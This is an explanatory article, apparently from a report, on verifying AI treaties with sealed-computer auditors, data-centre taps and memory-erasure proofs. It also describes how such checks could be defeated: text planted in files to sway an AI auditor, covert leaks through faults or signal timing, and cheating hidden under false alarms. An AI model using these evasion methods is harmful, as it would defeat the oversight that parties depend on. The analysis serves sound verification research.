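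*If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal for AI treaties, also combines unrestricted analysis with a restricted output. An auditing computer may run any analysis on a small sample of a data centre's traffic, but it may output only a signed message that the sample complied with the treaty and that the recorded inputs reproduce the outputs. This protects the operator from theft but gives it no say over what the auditor looks for.

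In another of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, a landlord's cameras record everything that happens in a rented business space, and a model reports only whether the tenant has severely damaged it. Changing only the prompt would let the same system report whether the tenant has sublet a room or hired more staff, still in one word a day. The tenant is protected because both sides must approve the prompt, so the hardware's attestation has to cover it. Google could safely leave the prompt out of the phone's policy because the noise protects each user. But a landlord or treaty partner who can change the prompt without the other side's approval can ask any yes-or-no question.

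## AI auditors that run a jointly signed plan in a sealed computer

In Google's design, whoever controls the prompt controls what the verifier looks for. Two systems from 2026 handle that control in opposite ways, though both run the auditor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Auditor in a box runs only a plan that both parties have signed. Agentic Witnessing lets an AI auditor decide which secret files to read, but limits the number of questions it answers and the length of each answer.

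### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to run a technical check. The simplest is a hard-coded test, which is software whose analysis is fixed in advance. Both parties can read it and predict what it will do. But its developers have to foresee every form the prover's records might take, which is difficult unless the agreement also specifies their format.

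Human auditors can follow a lead, such as a mention of an undeclared model in a training log. But whatever they learn along the way is itself a disclosure, and they will remember it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping these intermediate results very short, and perhaps physically isolating volunteers who have seen them.

AI auditors could follow leads too, and their operators can wipe their memory afterwards. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this, so they developed their own proposals as hard-coded tests. An auditor that follows leads can find things a fixed test would miss, but neither party knows beforehand what it will read or what will persuade it.

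The parties make a separate choice about how much information leaves the sealed computer. The verifying side could receive anything from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results. Baker and colleagues describe a middle option in which it receives the verdict plus a fixed amount of further information, which might identify the part of a declaration that needs a closer look.

Hard-coded tests already run in trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which an auditor and a model's developer load the model, the audit code and a set of test questions into a TEE, which runs the test and produces an attested result for a public registry. This cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells computing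 inside TEEs, reports working on a similar arrangement with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The auditor supplies the test, the laboratory supplies its model's weights, and the auditor receives only the agreed results.

### An audit under a signed plan

Auditor in a box is an open-source prototype, and a 2026 workshop paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, describes the same kind of protocol. The paper addresses a dispute between AI companies, which want to scan conversations for misuse, and their customers, who have no technical way to check what the companies are scanning for.

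In one of the prototype's examples, a company wants to know what share of a user's chats are about work. The user is the prover and the company is the verifier. They first write a Plan that names the inputs, every step of the computation and the output. Some steps are short programs whose exact text both parties sign. Others call a named open language model and must satisfy written rules. Before signing, each party can read every step and try it on its own data.

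The TEE then starts and issues its attestation, which both parties can compare with the published code. They encrypt their inputs so that only the TEE can read them. From this point neither side can see the other's data or any intermediate result.

Inside the sealed computer, the model first checks the company's question against the signed policy. If the policy doesn't allow the question, the analysis never runs. Otherwise the model sorts the conversations, and an ordinary program scans the result for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. After a final check against the policy, the company receives the counts. A log records the signatures, the outcome of each stage and any appeals, but not the messages.

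Both parties must sign again to widen the policy, which is a protection Google's analytics system did not offer for its prompts. But a language model decides whether a question falls within the policy, so a borderline question might get through without any change to its wording. A treaty could avoid this by having the parties sign the exact question and using a simple program to reject any other.

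The design also allows appeals. A wrongly accused party can correct the data or propose a second question whose answer would clear it, and both steps run inside the TEE under signed prompts. The designers reason that there is always some evidence against a false accusation, so they expect appeals to resolve nearly every dispute. That seems too hopeful, because the evidence may be secret or fall outside the data that the Plan admits. Appeals also add output, because the model writes a few words for a public log after each successful one.

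When used for monitoring, the design no longer relies on deletion. The company keeps encrypted logs of conversations, and only the TEE holds the key. The logs let the monitor notice a series of requests that are harmless individually but dangerous together. However, a later Plan could open them for another purpose if both parties signed it, or a security flaw could expose them.

To check AI laboratories, the designers would combine a human investigator with a fixed test. An outside auditor would first work inside the laboratory with wide access, learn which questions matter, and turn one into a Plan that reports perhaps one bit a week. The auditor would return periodically to confirm that the Plan is still connected to the laboratory's real systems and to look for new questions. These visits are essential because a fixed test cannot detect forbidden work in a system it has no access to, and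 they also mean that the list of questions would regularly grow.

So far the prototype has only been tested in demonstrations. It runs its example Plans from start to finish in a real TEE hosted by Tinfoil. No hostile party has tried to defeat it, and the public demonstration lets anyone sign in as both sides and see each side's data. These demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often the verdicts are right.

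### An auditor that chooses its own evidence

Some questions, such as whether a company's code does what its published paper claims, are hard to turn into a fixed plan. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) addresses these with an AI auditor that sits between a verifier, who has the questions, and a prover, who has secret files. The auditor inspects the files inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

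The prover first signs a ticket that limits how many questions the verifier may ask (for example, 40) and how many file requests or searches the auditor may make per question (for example, 50). The prover then starts the auditor and checks the attestation. The auditor's source code is public, so both sides can read it beforehand. The prover also hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes.

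The verifier connects and checks for itself that it has reached the expected auditor. Its AI breaks a broad question into smaller true-or-false questions for the auditor, choosing each one based on the answers so far. To answer, the auditor can list, search or read the prover's files. Whenever it reads a file, it compares the file's hash with the one on the list and stops the audit if they differ, so the prover cannot substitute a cleaner version partway through.

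Every exchange between the auditor and the prover adds to a running hash,

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

where qᵢ is the auditor's request, aᵢ is the prover's reply, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Each value depends on the one before, so altering any earlier exchange would change every later value. Both sides sign as they go.

A filter lets out only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. The auditor sends its answer to the prover, which countersigns it, and the verifier then receives a signed certificate without reasons. At the end of the session, the auditor writes a full record of the questions, files and reasoning, and encrypts it so that only the prover can read it. The prover sees which files the auditor opens as it opens them, but has no say over the questions. The verifier sees each answer but never the files, and sees the reasoning only if the prover releases it, for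 instance to a court. Because the prover countersigns first, it could withhold a verdict it dislikes, so a treaty would have to specify how to treat a missing verdict.

Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools, which found no way to forge a verdict or expose the files in the modelled exchanges. These proofs do not cover the language model's judgement. A prover could plant text in its files to sway the model, and Rowstron concedes that the auditor cannot avoid reading it. He relies on deterrence, since the signed record would preserve the planted text as evidence. But the prover holds the readable copy of that record, and a verifier that has received a favourable verdict may have no reason to demand it. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to deter companies, but it is much weaker between states.

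### The test on 21 papers

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers whose code was public, treating the code as secret. The verifier's AI asked five questions about each project. He then repeated the test with the same code but gave the verifier a different paper, chosen at random. The counts below come from both tests.

| Question about the code | With the right paper | With a wrong paper | Projects whose answer changed |
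|---|---|---|---|
| Does it implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Does it seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

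The auditor did well on the first two questions. It rejected every wrong paper, and Rowstron judged its five unexpected answers about the right papers to be correct. One project, for example, lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. Unrelated papers are easy to reject, but the auditor also passed a harder test. When Rowstron ran it on a draft of his own paper, it noticed that he had not yet programmed the limits on questions that the draft described.

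The last three questions concern only the code, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron puts the figure at under 20 per cent, which is right only if the total includes the answers to all five questions. On cryptography, the answers for five projects switched between yes and no. Part of the inconsistency may come from the verifier's AI, which asks different small questions each time and condenses the answers into one word. Newer models may be more consistent, but a government would need evidence of that before acting on a single run.

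Rowstron also gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the code and papers to check the answers. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disputed 11 of the other 63 answers, though for three of those it disputed only the reasons. Both systems used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and could make the same mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand, so the true error rate is unknown.

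The system carried nothing over from one main question to the next, and this statelessness led it to contradict itself about a project called StreamBox. The auditor correctly reported that StreamBox did not implement its paper, and Gemini CLI found that the project's source files were empty shells. The system later rated the same code as complete, of prototype quality and faulty in its cryptography.

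The 21 audits took about 19½ hours in total, with each lasting 20 to 85 minutes, and the language model accounted for nearly all of that time. Gemini CLI finished in under two hours, with a person prompting it along the way. Rowstron gives no cost in money. He simulated the TEE and its attestation on an ordinary computer and sent the auditor's requests to Google's model over the internet, so the test measured how well the auditor investigates, not whether the system keeps files secret. A small model inside the TEE would keep everything sealed, but Rowstron didn't evaluate one and expects it to perform worse.

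### How far a short answer keeps an investigator narrow

Rowstron's output limit is 80 bits, since each of the 40 allowed questions has four possible answers and so releases at most two bits. That is too few to leak a whole 256-bit key, but four sessions could release up to 320 bits, so the parties also need a limit across all sessions. The 21 audits used between 23 and 54 questions each. Seven used more than 40, and would have run out if the limit covered all five parts of an audit together.

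The budget limits how much information gets out but not its subject. The verifier's AI received only these short answers but still wrote detailed paragraphs about each project, including what language the code was in, which components existed and which files were missing. It had the paper as a guide, and a rival's intelligence service would also start with some knowledge. With eighty bits, such a service could learn whether a laboratory has adopted each of several dozen techniques.

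The output limit does not restrict what the auditor reads either. In the test it made between 204 and 1,046 requests for each project. If a treaty fixes one question that both sides have signed, and the auditor can only read files and return one bit, this wide reading reveals no more than a hard-coded test would. The remaining drawback is that neither side can predict which evidence will decide the verdict. If the verifier may choose its questions as it goes, the design limits only the length of each answer. Rowstron notes that the protocol could easily let the prover approve each question first, and a treaty should require this.

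Even an auditor limited to a fixed question would face pressure to expand. Rowstron warns readers not to rely on the one-word answer without the explanation, and suggests reporting probabilities where more detail is needed. He also describes letting the auditor run the prover's code as another easy extension. Each change would improve the audit, but reporting a probability would lengthen the output, and running code would let the auditor do more than read. Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents applies here, because an auditor is more useful the more freely it can investigate.

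### What attestation shows

Both systems depend on attestation, which *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines in detail. The chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The parties can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the program they approved. But the attestation would still be valid if the approved program mistakenly counted only half of each training run.

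The hash must also correspond to source code that people have read. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the source into an identical program file, but this is not yet normal practice. The hash must also cover any settings that affect behaviour. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it identified incomplete coverage as a major source of weaknesses. The hash describes the program at launch, so the design must also prevent changes while the program runs.

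Attestation covers one sealed area of a machine, so it cannot rule out other work elsewhere. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. An auditor could find nothing wrong with any attested program and still miss a run of that size.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have all built AI services on this technology, and users' software can check the attestation when it connects. Gloria Z hopes that treaty verification could build on these products, because companies have a commercial reason to fix weaknesses in them. But the products mainly guard against a dishonest operator or a rogue employee. A state under inspection would have the machines in its own buildings and could pressure the companies that make them.

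### What reading the code and weights can show

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. As it grows, proving that the code meets its specification becomes impractical. Rowstron kept his auditor's software as small as he could, but it still came to 86.3 megabytes, not counting the language model.

The trusted computing base (TCB) extends from the auditor's software through the operating system to the chip. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties disclose the relevant designs at each level, confirm that the installed version matches, test it thoroughly and fix any flaws they find. They warn that this may be slow and expensive and may require companies to reveal trade secrets, the problem the sealed computer was meant to reduce.

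Since nobody can yet predict a language model's verdicts from its weights, the parties have to test it. If a model passes n independent tests without an error, its true error rate p on similar cases is probably below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5 per cent at roughly that value. Ten thousand clean tests would suggest an error rate below 0.03 per cent. A prover who wants to cheat will look for cases unlike the ones tested, where this bound does not hold.

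The model under inspection poses the same problem. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) want outside evaluators to study a model's internal workings to uncover risks that its answers do not reveal. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could allow that without handing over the weights. But this would mean widening what the verifier examines, and researchers cannot yet reliably interpret much of a model's internal workings.

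Inspection can also help a cheater by revealing what the auditor checks. Auditor in a box suggests that each side add its own secret filter to detect text meant to manipulate the model. Secret filters would break the rule that both sides can read everything, so to limit the risk, the paper proposes that they only read data and return a few bits. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest keeping some details of a verification system secret and publishing others for experts to test.

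### Trust in the chip maker

Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys could in principle vouch for a program that never ran. The main manufacturers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, so a Chinese government that accepted their attestations would be trusting companies subject to American law. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country, and considers this dependence the biggest open question about trusted execution environments (TEEs). Requiring signatures from several independent parties would spread the trust. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders examine how the security hardware is designed, but it remains hard to check how the chips are made.

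Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier can more easily be sure of its own equipment, because it can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. But the prover would then have to put its secrets into a machine its rival chose. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes an audit that does not require both sides to trust the same digital component.

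## Data-centre audits that release only a verdict

Two rival states that rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) have to trust the same chip. Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes a way to avoid this in the 2026 working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Each state would place its own computers in the other's data centres to check the work there. Those computers would handle the host's most sensitive data, but only a verdict would leave the building. Some supporters call the design the Glass Perimeter, because the only components both sides must trust are simple ones such as glass fibres. Nobody has built it, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for experts to criticise.

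Cankaya assumes the worst about both parties. The prover is a government that colludes with all its companies to break the rules, and the verifier is a government that wants to steal the prover's models. But he also assumes that each wants to keep its cheating secret, so a single failed attempt could ruin it. Checks then deter cheating as long as

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

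If a state would gain 10 units by breaking the treaty and lose 100 if exposed, checks that caught one attempt in five would be enough to deter it.

The design covers much more than a limit on training. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to develop a model, would not prevent covert AI development. Under his sample rules, data centres could run only approved models, and nobody could use them for purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. He considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and the verifier would need evidence of every separate computation to do so.

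### The path of one request

Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. The question reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through an optical fibre that carries all the group's outside communication. A network tap on this fibre copies everything that passes, divides it into blocks and calculates a hash of each block without interpreting the contents, so one hash might cover half of the question and part of somebody else's file. The tap sends out only the hashes. It omits timestamps because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

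The verifier collects the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it exactly. The prover also writes a manifest, an index in which it claims, for example, that certain hashes cover the answer to a particular request.

Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends the list into a sealed room in the data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. If the list includes the hashes for the chatbot question, the prover has to hand over the matching traffic and the records needed to repeat the work. Each cluster then goes through the same steps:

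1. It hashes the traffic and compares the result with what the tap sent out.
2. It pieces together the question and answer and compares them with the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on the question again and checks that the same answer comes out.
4. It screens the exchange for forbidden uses.

The clusters release a verdict only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the message can contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they find a violation, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

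A prover who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails outright, but some audits would end without a verdict. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the clusters disagree, and in that case nothing leaves the room.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

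The audit needs to reproduce the model's answer exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, because each sum of 100.4 rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds up to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. Cankaya proposes that the prover record these details, and he has reproduced the rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

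A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact repeat, and that any update could introduce one. Cankaya replied that most software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on the steps before it. Cankaya suggests starting with requests, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. His design is therefore least ready to enforce the central rule of MIRI's draft agreement, a cap on the computing used for training.

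The verifier may also have no trustworthy chips fast enough to run a large model. Cankaya would pair fast, untrusted chips with a small device that the verifier trusts. The device would give the chips the question but not the prover's declared answer, so sabotaged chips could not simply return that answer. The device would then compare the chips' answer with the declared one.

### How both sides watch the outgoing link

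The prover won't let the verifier's devices handle its secrets unless it can see everything they send out. Cankaya would use an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter has no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, the splitter gives the prover an identical signal. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the two hashes match.

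The light could carry a hidden message even if the hashes match, for example in slight changes of wavelength or in the gaps between signals. The prover would therefore pass the signal through its own gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light. The gateway can also send data in batches or after random delays, which removes any message hidden in the timing. Because the gateway could alter the hashes, another splitter sends the verifier's device a copy of the gateway's output to compare with the original. Verdicts leave the sealed room in the same way.

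The verifier's requests enter the room through a link that carries light in only one direction. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. The prover can also watch for light travelling the wrong way.

Cankaya has not settled where the verifier's end of the link should be. The prover controls the building, so it could try to stop hashes or verdicts from leaving. The verifier could station a representative in or near the data centre, and would also notice if expected messages failed to arrive.

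### How many checks are enough

The verifier can check only a tiny share of the traffic. If n random checks find no violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules, the same limit that applies to a model's error rate after n clean tests. The limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks would be as informative there as in a fleet a hundredth the size. Cheating also becomes easier to catch the longer it continues. A prover who breaks the rules in one request in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of being detected on a day with 300 checks, and a 95 per cent chance over ten such days.

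A small percentage of a huge fleet can still be a lot of computing. One per cent of 200,000 chips is 2,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 0.03 per cent, 60 chips would need about 16 months. A treaty on training would therefore need thousands of checks, and a larger fleet would need more to keep the amount of hidden computing equally small.

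Sampling is almost useless when one violation is enough to cause harm. If a model answered a single forbidden question about a pathogen among the day's 17 billion, 10,000 checks would have about one chance in 1.7 million of finding it. No realistic penalty would deter a cheat at those odds. The method suits rules against activities that are harmful only on a large scale.

Cankaya's alternative to the sealed room is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the prover show that a declared model produced an answer without putting any data into the verifier's computers. He cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit violations to 0.028 per cent. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips, but nobody has shown that the trend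 continues that far. Standard zero-knowledge proofs also reveal the model's architecture, and reproducing a chip's rounding errors inside one is an unsolved problem. If the treaty bans certain uses, the screening software would have to run inside a proof too.

### Leaking a secret by failing

A verifier's computer in the sealed room can't add anything to a message, because the other computers would disagree and the message wouldn't be released. But its makers could program it to give a wrong verdict whenever it found a particular secret in the data. The computers would then disagree, and the missing verdict would signal to the verifier that the secret was there, while looking like a malfunction. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault. He proposes that the parties agree on a fault budget, a tolerated rate of faults above which they investigate.

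The budget must depend on the number of checks as well as the number of faults, because if the verifier learns which check failed, the position of the fault also carries information. One fault among 10,000 checks can occur in 10,000 places, so it can convey about 13 bits, enough to pick one name from a list of 8,000 customers. Ten faults could convey about 111 bits. The parties could reduce this by releasing a single verdict for the whole day's checks, so that a fault would reveal only that something had failed. However, an honest malfunction would then hold up the whole day's result.

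Cankaya is much stricter about leaks from the sealed room than about leaks from the prover's own servers. On the servers, the danger is that the prover secretly runs AI work and sends out the results. This is impractical if the hidden channel is slow enough, so he aims to keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second. In the sealed room, programmable machines under the verifier's control work directly on model weights, customer data and training data, so he writes that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". For example, a single bit could confirm that a laboratory uses a certain training technique. The room is small, possibly three server racks, so heavy protection is practical. He leaves open how much leakage, if any, the parties should accept from technical failures and repeated attempts.

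### Fixed taps and programmable screening

The parts of the system differ greatly in how easily someone could give them a new job:

| Part | What it does | How each side gains confidence in it | How its job could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Copies a light signal | Both sides inspect it | Someone replaces it |
| Network tap | Hashes traffic | The verifier trusts it, and the prover recomputes its output | Someone replaces or reconfigures the circuit |
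| Computers in the sealed room | Repeat and screen the work | Each side trusts its own and compares verdicts | Someone loads new software |

Cankaya wants the taps to be as simple as possible, with circuits that hash data and run no software. This protects against hackers and keeps the taps narrow, because a tap that can only produce hashes can't start reporting who sent a message. But he suggests building the taps from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits an engineer can rewrite after manufacture. The taps would therefore stay fixed only if both sides can make sure nobody rewrites them.

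He advises researchers to stop trying to build complex processors that rival states would both trust, because saboteurs can alter a chip during manufacture without adding any parts. Fixed circuits are easier to check. He cites TRIS, a warhead inspection device whose custom hardware performs one specific operation, and a tap design published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which mutually distrustful processors check one another's hashes. But a fixed circuit can't determine whether a conversation amounts to fraud, so the sealed room needs flexible computers and relies on comparing several of them for protection.

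Cankaya wants the screening to be programmable so that when the rules change, governments can enforce the new ones without new hardware. As long as the prover keeps the recorded traffic, the verifier can also re-examine it later with better software. A cheat who fools this year's program must therefore also fool every later one, without knowing how those will work.

The same features remove two of the limits that keep a verifier narrow. The question is no longer fixed, because the room can run any program loaded into it. Records also persist, because the verifier keeps the hashes and the prover keeps an archive that it must produce on demand. Cankaya chose to identify every computation because, in principle, the evidence would let the parties "screen for any governance objective". A government could therefore search years of existing records for something nobody had thought of when the treaty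 began. For instance, in the third year of a treaty that had only checked for approved models, one side might propose searching the archive for military planning.

Cankaya expects inspector agents to do much of the screening. He cites a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model reads a data centre's power use, temperature and other measurements to tell whether the chips were training a model or answering requests. It reports its confidence and the signals behind its verdict, so the output is already longer than a yes or no. Checking a model against a list of approved ones is an exact task that a short program can do. A treaty that required only this check would need no inspector agent, but would miss forbidden uses of approved models.

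### Who approves new screening software

Cankaya notes that a very simple device could check that both the prover and the verifier had signed a program before the room ran it. His draft doesn't set out who would sign, how long they would have to examine a program, or what would happen if one side refused. These details matter because the signature is the prover's main protection against a new question. Once a program is running, a prover who refuses to hand over records fails the audit. The prover's own computers could block a verdict by returning a different result, but that would lead to an investigation.

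MIRI's draft agreement would give each superpower a veto in its Executive Council, and the same rule could apply to screening software. The OPCW's procedures for its chemical database are a more detailed model, requiring a notice period and a written reason for each new entry. Both sides would have to sign off on the question, the form of the answer and the sampling method as well as the code. Otherwise the verifier could use the manifest to pick the files that interested it most and run the approved program on those, instead of sampling at random.

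The parties could also limit how far back a new program may look. They could let improved software search old records for breaches of rules that applied at the time, but apply new rules only to new records. That would keep most of the software's benefit against cheats and prevent governments from judging past conduct by later rules. The limit would be easy to enforce on a simple program that compares models with a list. An inspector agent's prompt, however, may contain both the rule and the method of detection, so rewording it could unintentionally extend the rule. Letting the prover delete its records after a set date would be simpler, but a cheat that had not been caught by then would be safe.

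Comparing verdicts gives less protection when the screening depends on a language model. If all the clusters run the same model, they will share its mistakes and any hidden bias that somebody trained into it. If they run different models, they will often disagree. Three models that each made independent mistakes on 1 per cent of requests would disagree on about 3 per cent, and each disagreement would need an investigation.

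### When false alarms hide cheating

The 3/n rule assumes that each check finds a violation if there is one and never raises a false alarm. If the inspector agent catches only half of all violations, the limit doubles to 6/n. False alarms are a bigger problem, because the rule requires a clean set of checks, which the verifier will then hardly ever have.

Readers of Cankaya's draft objected to inspector agents mainly because of false alarms. One argued that the agents would raise so many that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Another added that a cheating prover would not need to avoid the samples, since it could keep its violations within the normal level of error and let the verifier get used to dismissing alarms.

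Suppose an inspector agent checks 10,000 requests a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. An honest prover would cause about 10 alarms a day, though chance would often make it 7 or 13. A prover who broke the rules in 0.03 per cent of requests would add three more, too few to distinguish from chance on a single day. Over 30 days, the honest prover's total would be about 300, give or take 17, and the cheating prover's would be about 390. The verifier could notice the difference only if it knew the honest rate, because a prover who had cheated from the start would have made 13 alarms a day look normal.

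Cankaya recognises part of this problem. He warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every technical error as a deliberate breach, and that cheats could take advantage if governments excused every error. He wants extensive tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms. The parties would also agree on a procedure for disclosing more at each stage until they know whether the cause was a fault or malice. He leaves out the details because they are partly political. The reader who raised the point about normal error disagreed, since the detector's own error rate limits what any procedure can establish.

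The objection applies most strongly to judgements about how people use a model. An exact check against a list of approved models, repeated on reliable hardware, should produce few false alarms, and each would deserve an investigation. A treaty could attach serious consequences to the results of this check and use the inspector agent only to choose which records to examine further. But further examination requires more disclosure, so frequent alarms from the agent would give the verifier a routine reason to request more information.

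Even a perfect audit covers only the data centres that have taps. When another reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that governments would also need to track chips, which he called a more political problem that his design does not address. He wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. A cheap system would give companies less reason to move their work elsewhere.

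### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI risks, but their published commitments do not include inspections. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments' texts, and neither passage mentions verification. The passages differ mainly in their name for the technology, which the American version calls "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

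Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The promise would also be hard to verify, because a record of a computation doesn't show whether a person made the final decision.

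Officials scheduled the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-linked Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents and a wider role for other countries as topics. Neither description of the agenda included checks on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

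The rivalry gives both governments reasons to hesitate. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Four days later Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

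Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published three days before the scheduled talks, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each could check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discuss how the countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. They stress that some of these methods are much less mature than others, and that workable arrangements will require more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. In the same week, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreed list of such duties would give a verifier specific requirements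 to check.

The incident channel may be of some use for verification before any treaty exists. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that a break-in by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Cankaya's audits would raise a similar question whenever a hash failed to match, and the two governments could gain experience in answering it by investigating break-ins together.

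## Proving that a verifier's memory has been erased

Most designs for a narrow verifier end each check by deleting the prover's data, and the prover usually has to trust that the deletion happened. Deleting a file normally removes only its index entry, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. If the prover asks the machine whether its memory is empty, the answer comes from software that the other side may have altered. Attestation can show that the machine loaded a program with a deletion step, but only to someone who trusts the chip maker.

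Engineers check that a verifier's old data is gone by having the machine prove that other data fills its memory, a method called proof of secure erasure. It comes from work on cheap connected devices, whose owners want to be sure that no malware survives a reset.

### Leaving no room for the old data

The party that wants the proof, called the challenger, sends the machine enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for parts of the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can return any part on demand only if it has stored all of it. Zeros would not work, because a cheating machine could keep its old data and answer "zero" to every request.

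In the earliest software version, published by Perito and Tsudik in 2010, the machine had to return a checksum of everything it received. The checksum's key was the last few bits to arrive, so the machine couldn't start computing the checksum early and discard data along the way. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols of this family on three small devices, none with more than 440 KB of memory. The slower devices could take several seconds to erase their memory and produce the proof.

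Newer versions ask for randomly chosen blocks of the new data. A machine that leaves out a fraction f of that data to make room for old data passes r requests with a probability of about (1 − f)ʳ. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 6 KB of malware in a device with 100 KB of memory. Each request would miss the malware 94 per cent of the time, so the chance that 112 requests all miss it is about one in 1,000.

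Each answer must also arrive within a time limit. Otherwise, a cheating machine could send the new data to another computer and fetch each block when asked. Earlier protocols assumed that nobody could communicate with the machine during the test, which might mean putting it in a Faraday cage. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that any computer helping it is too far away to answer in time.

### Growing the data from a short seed

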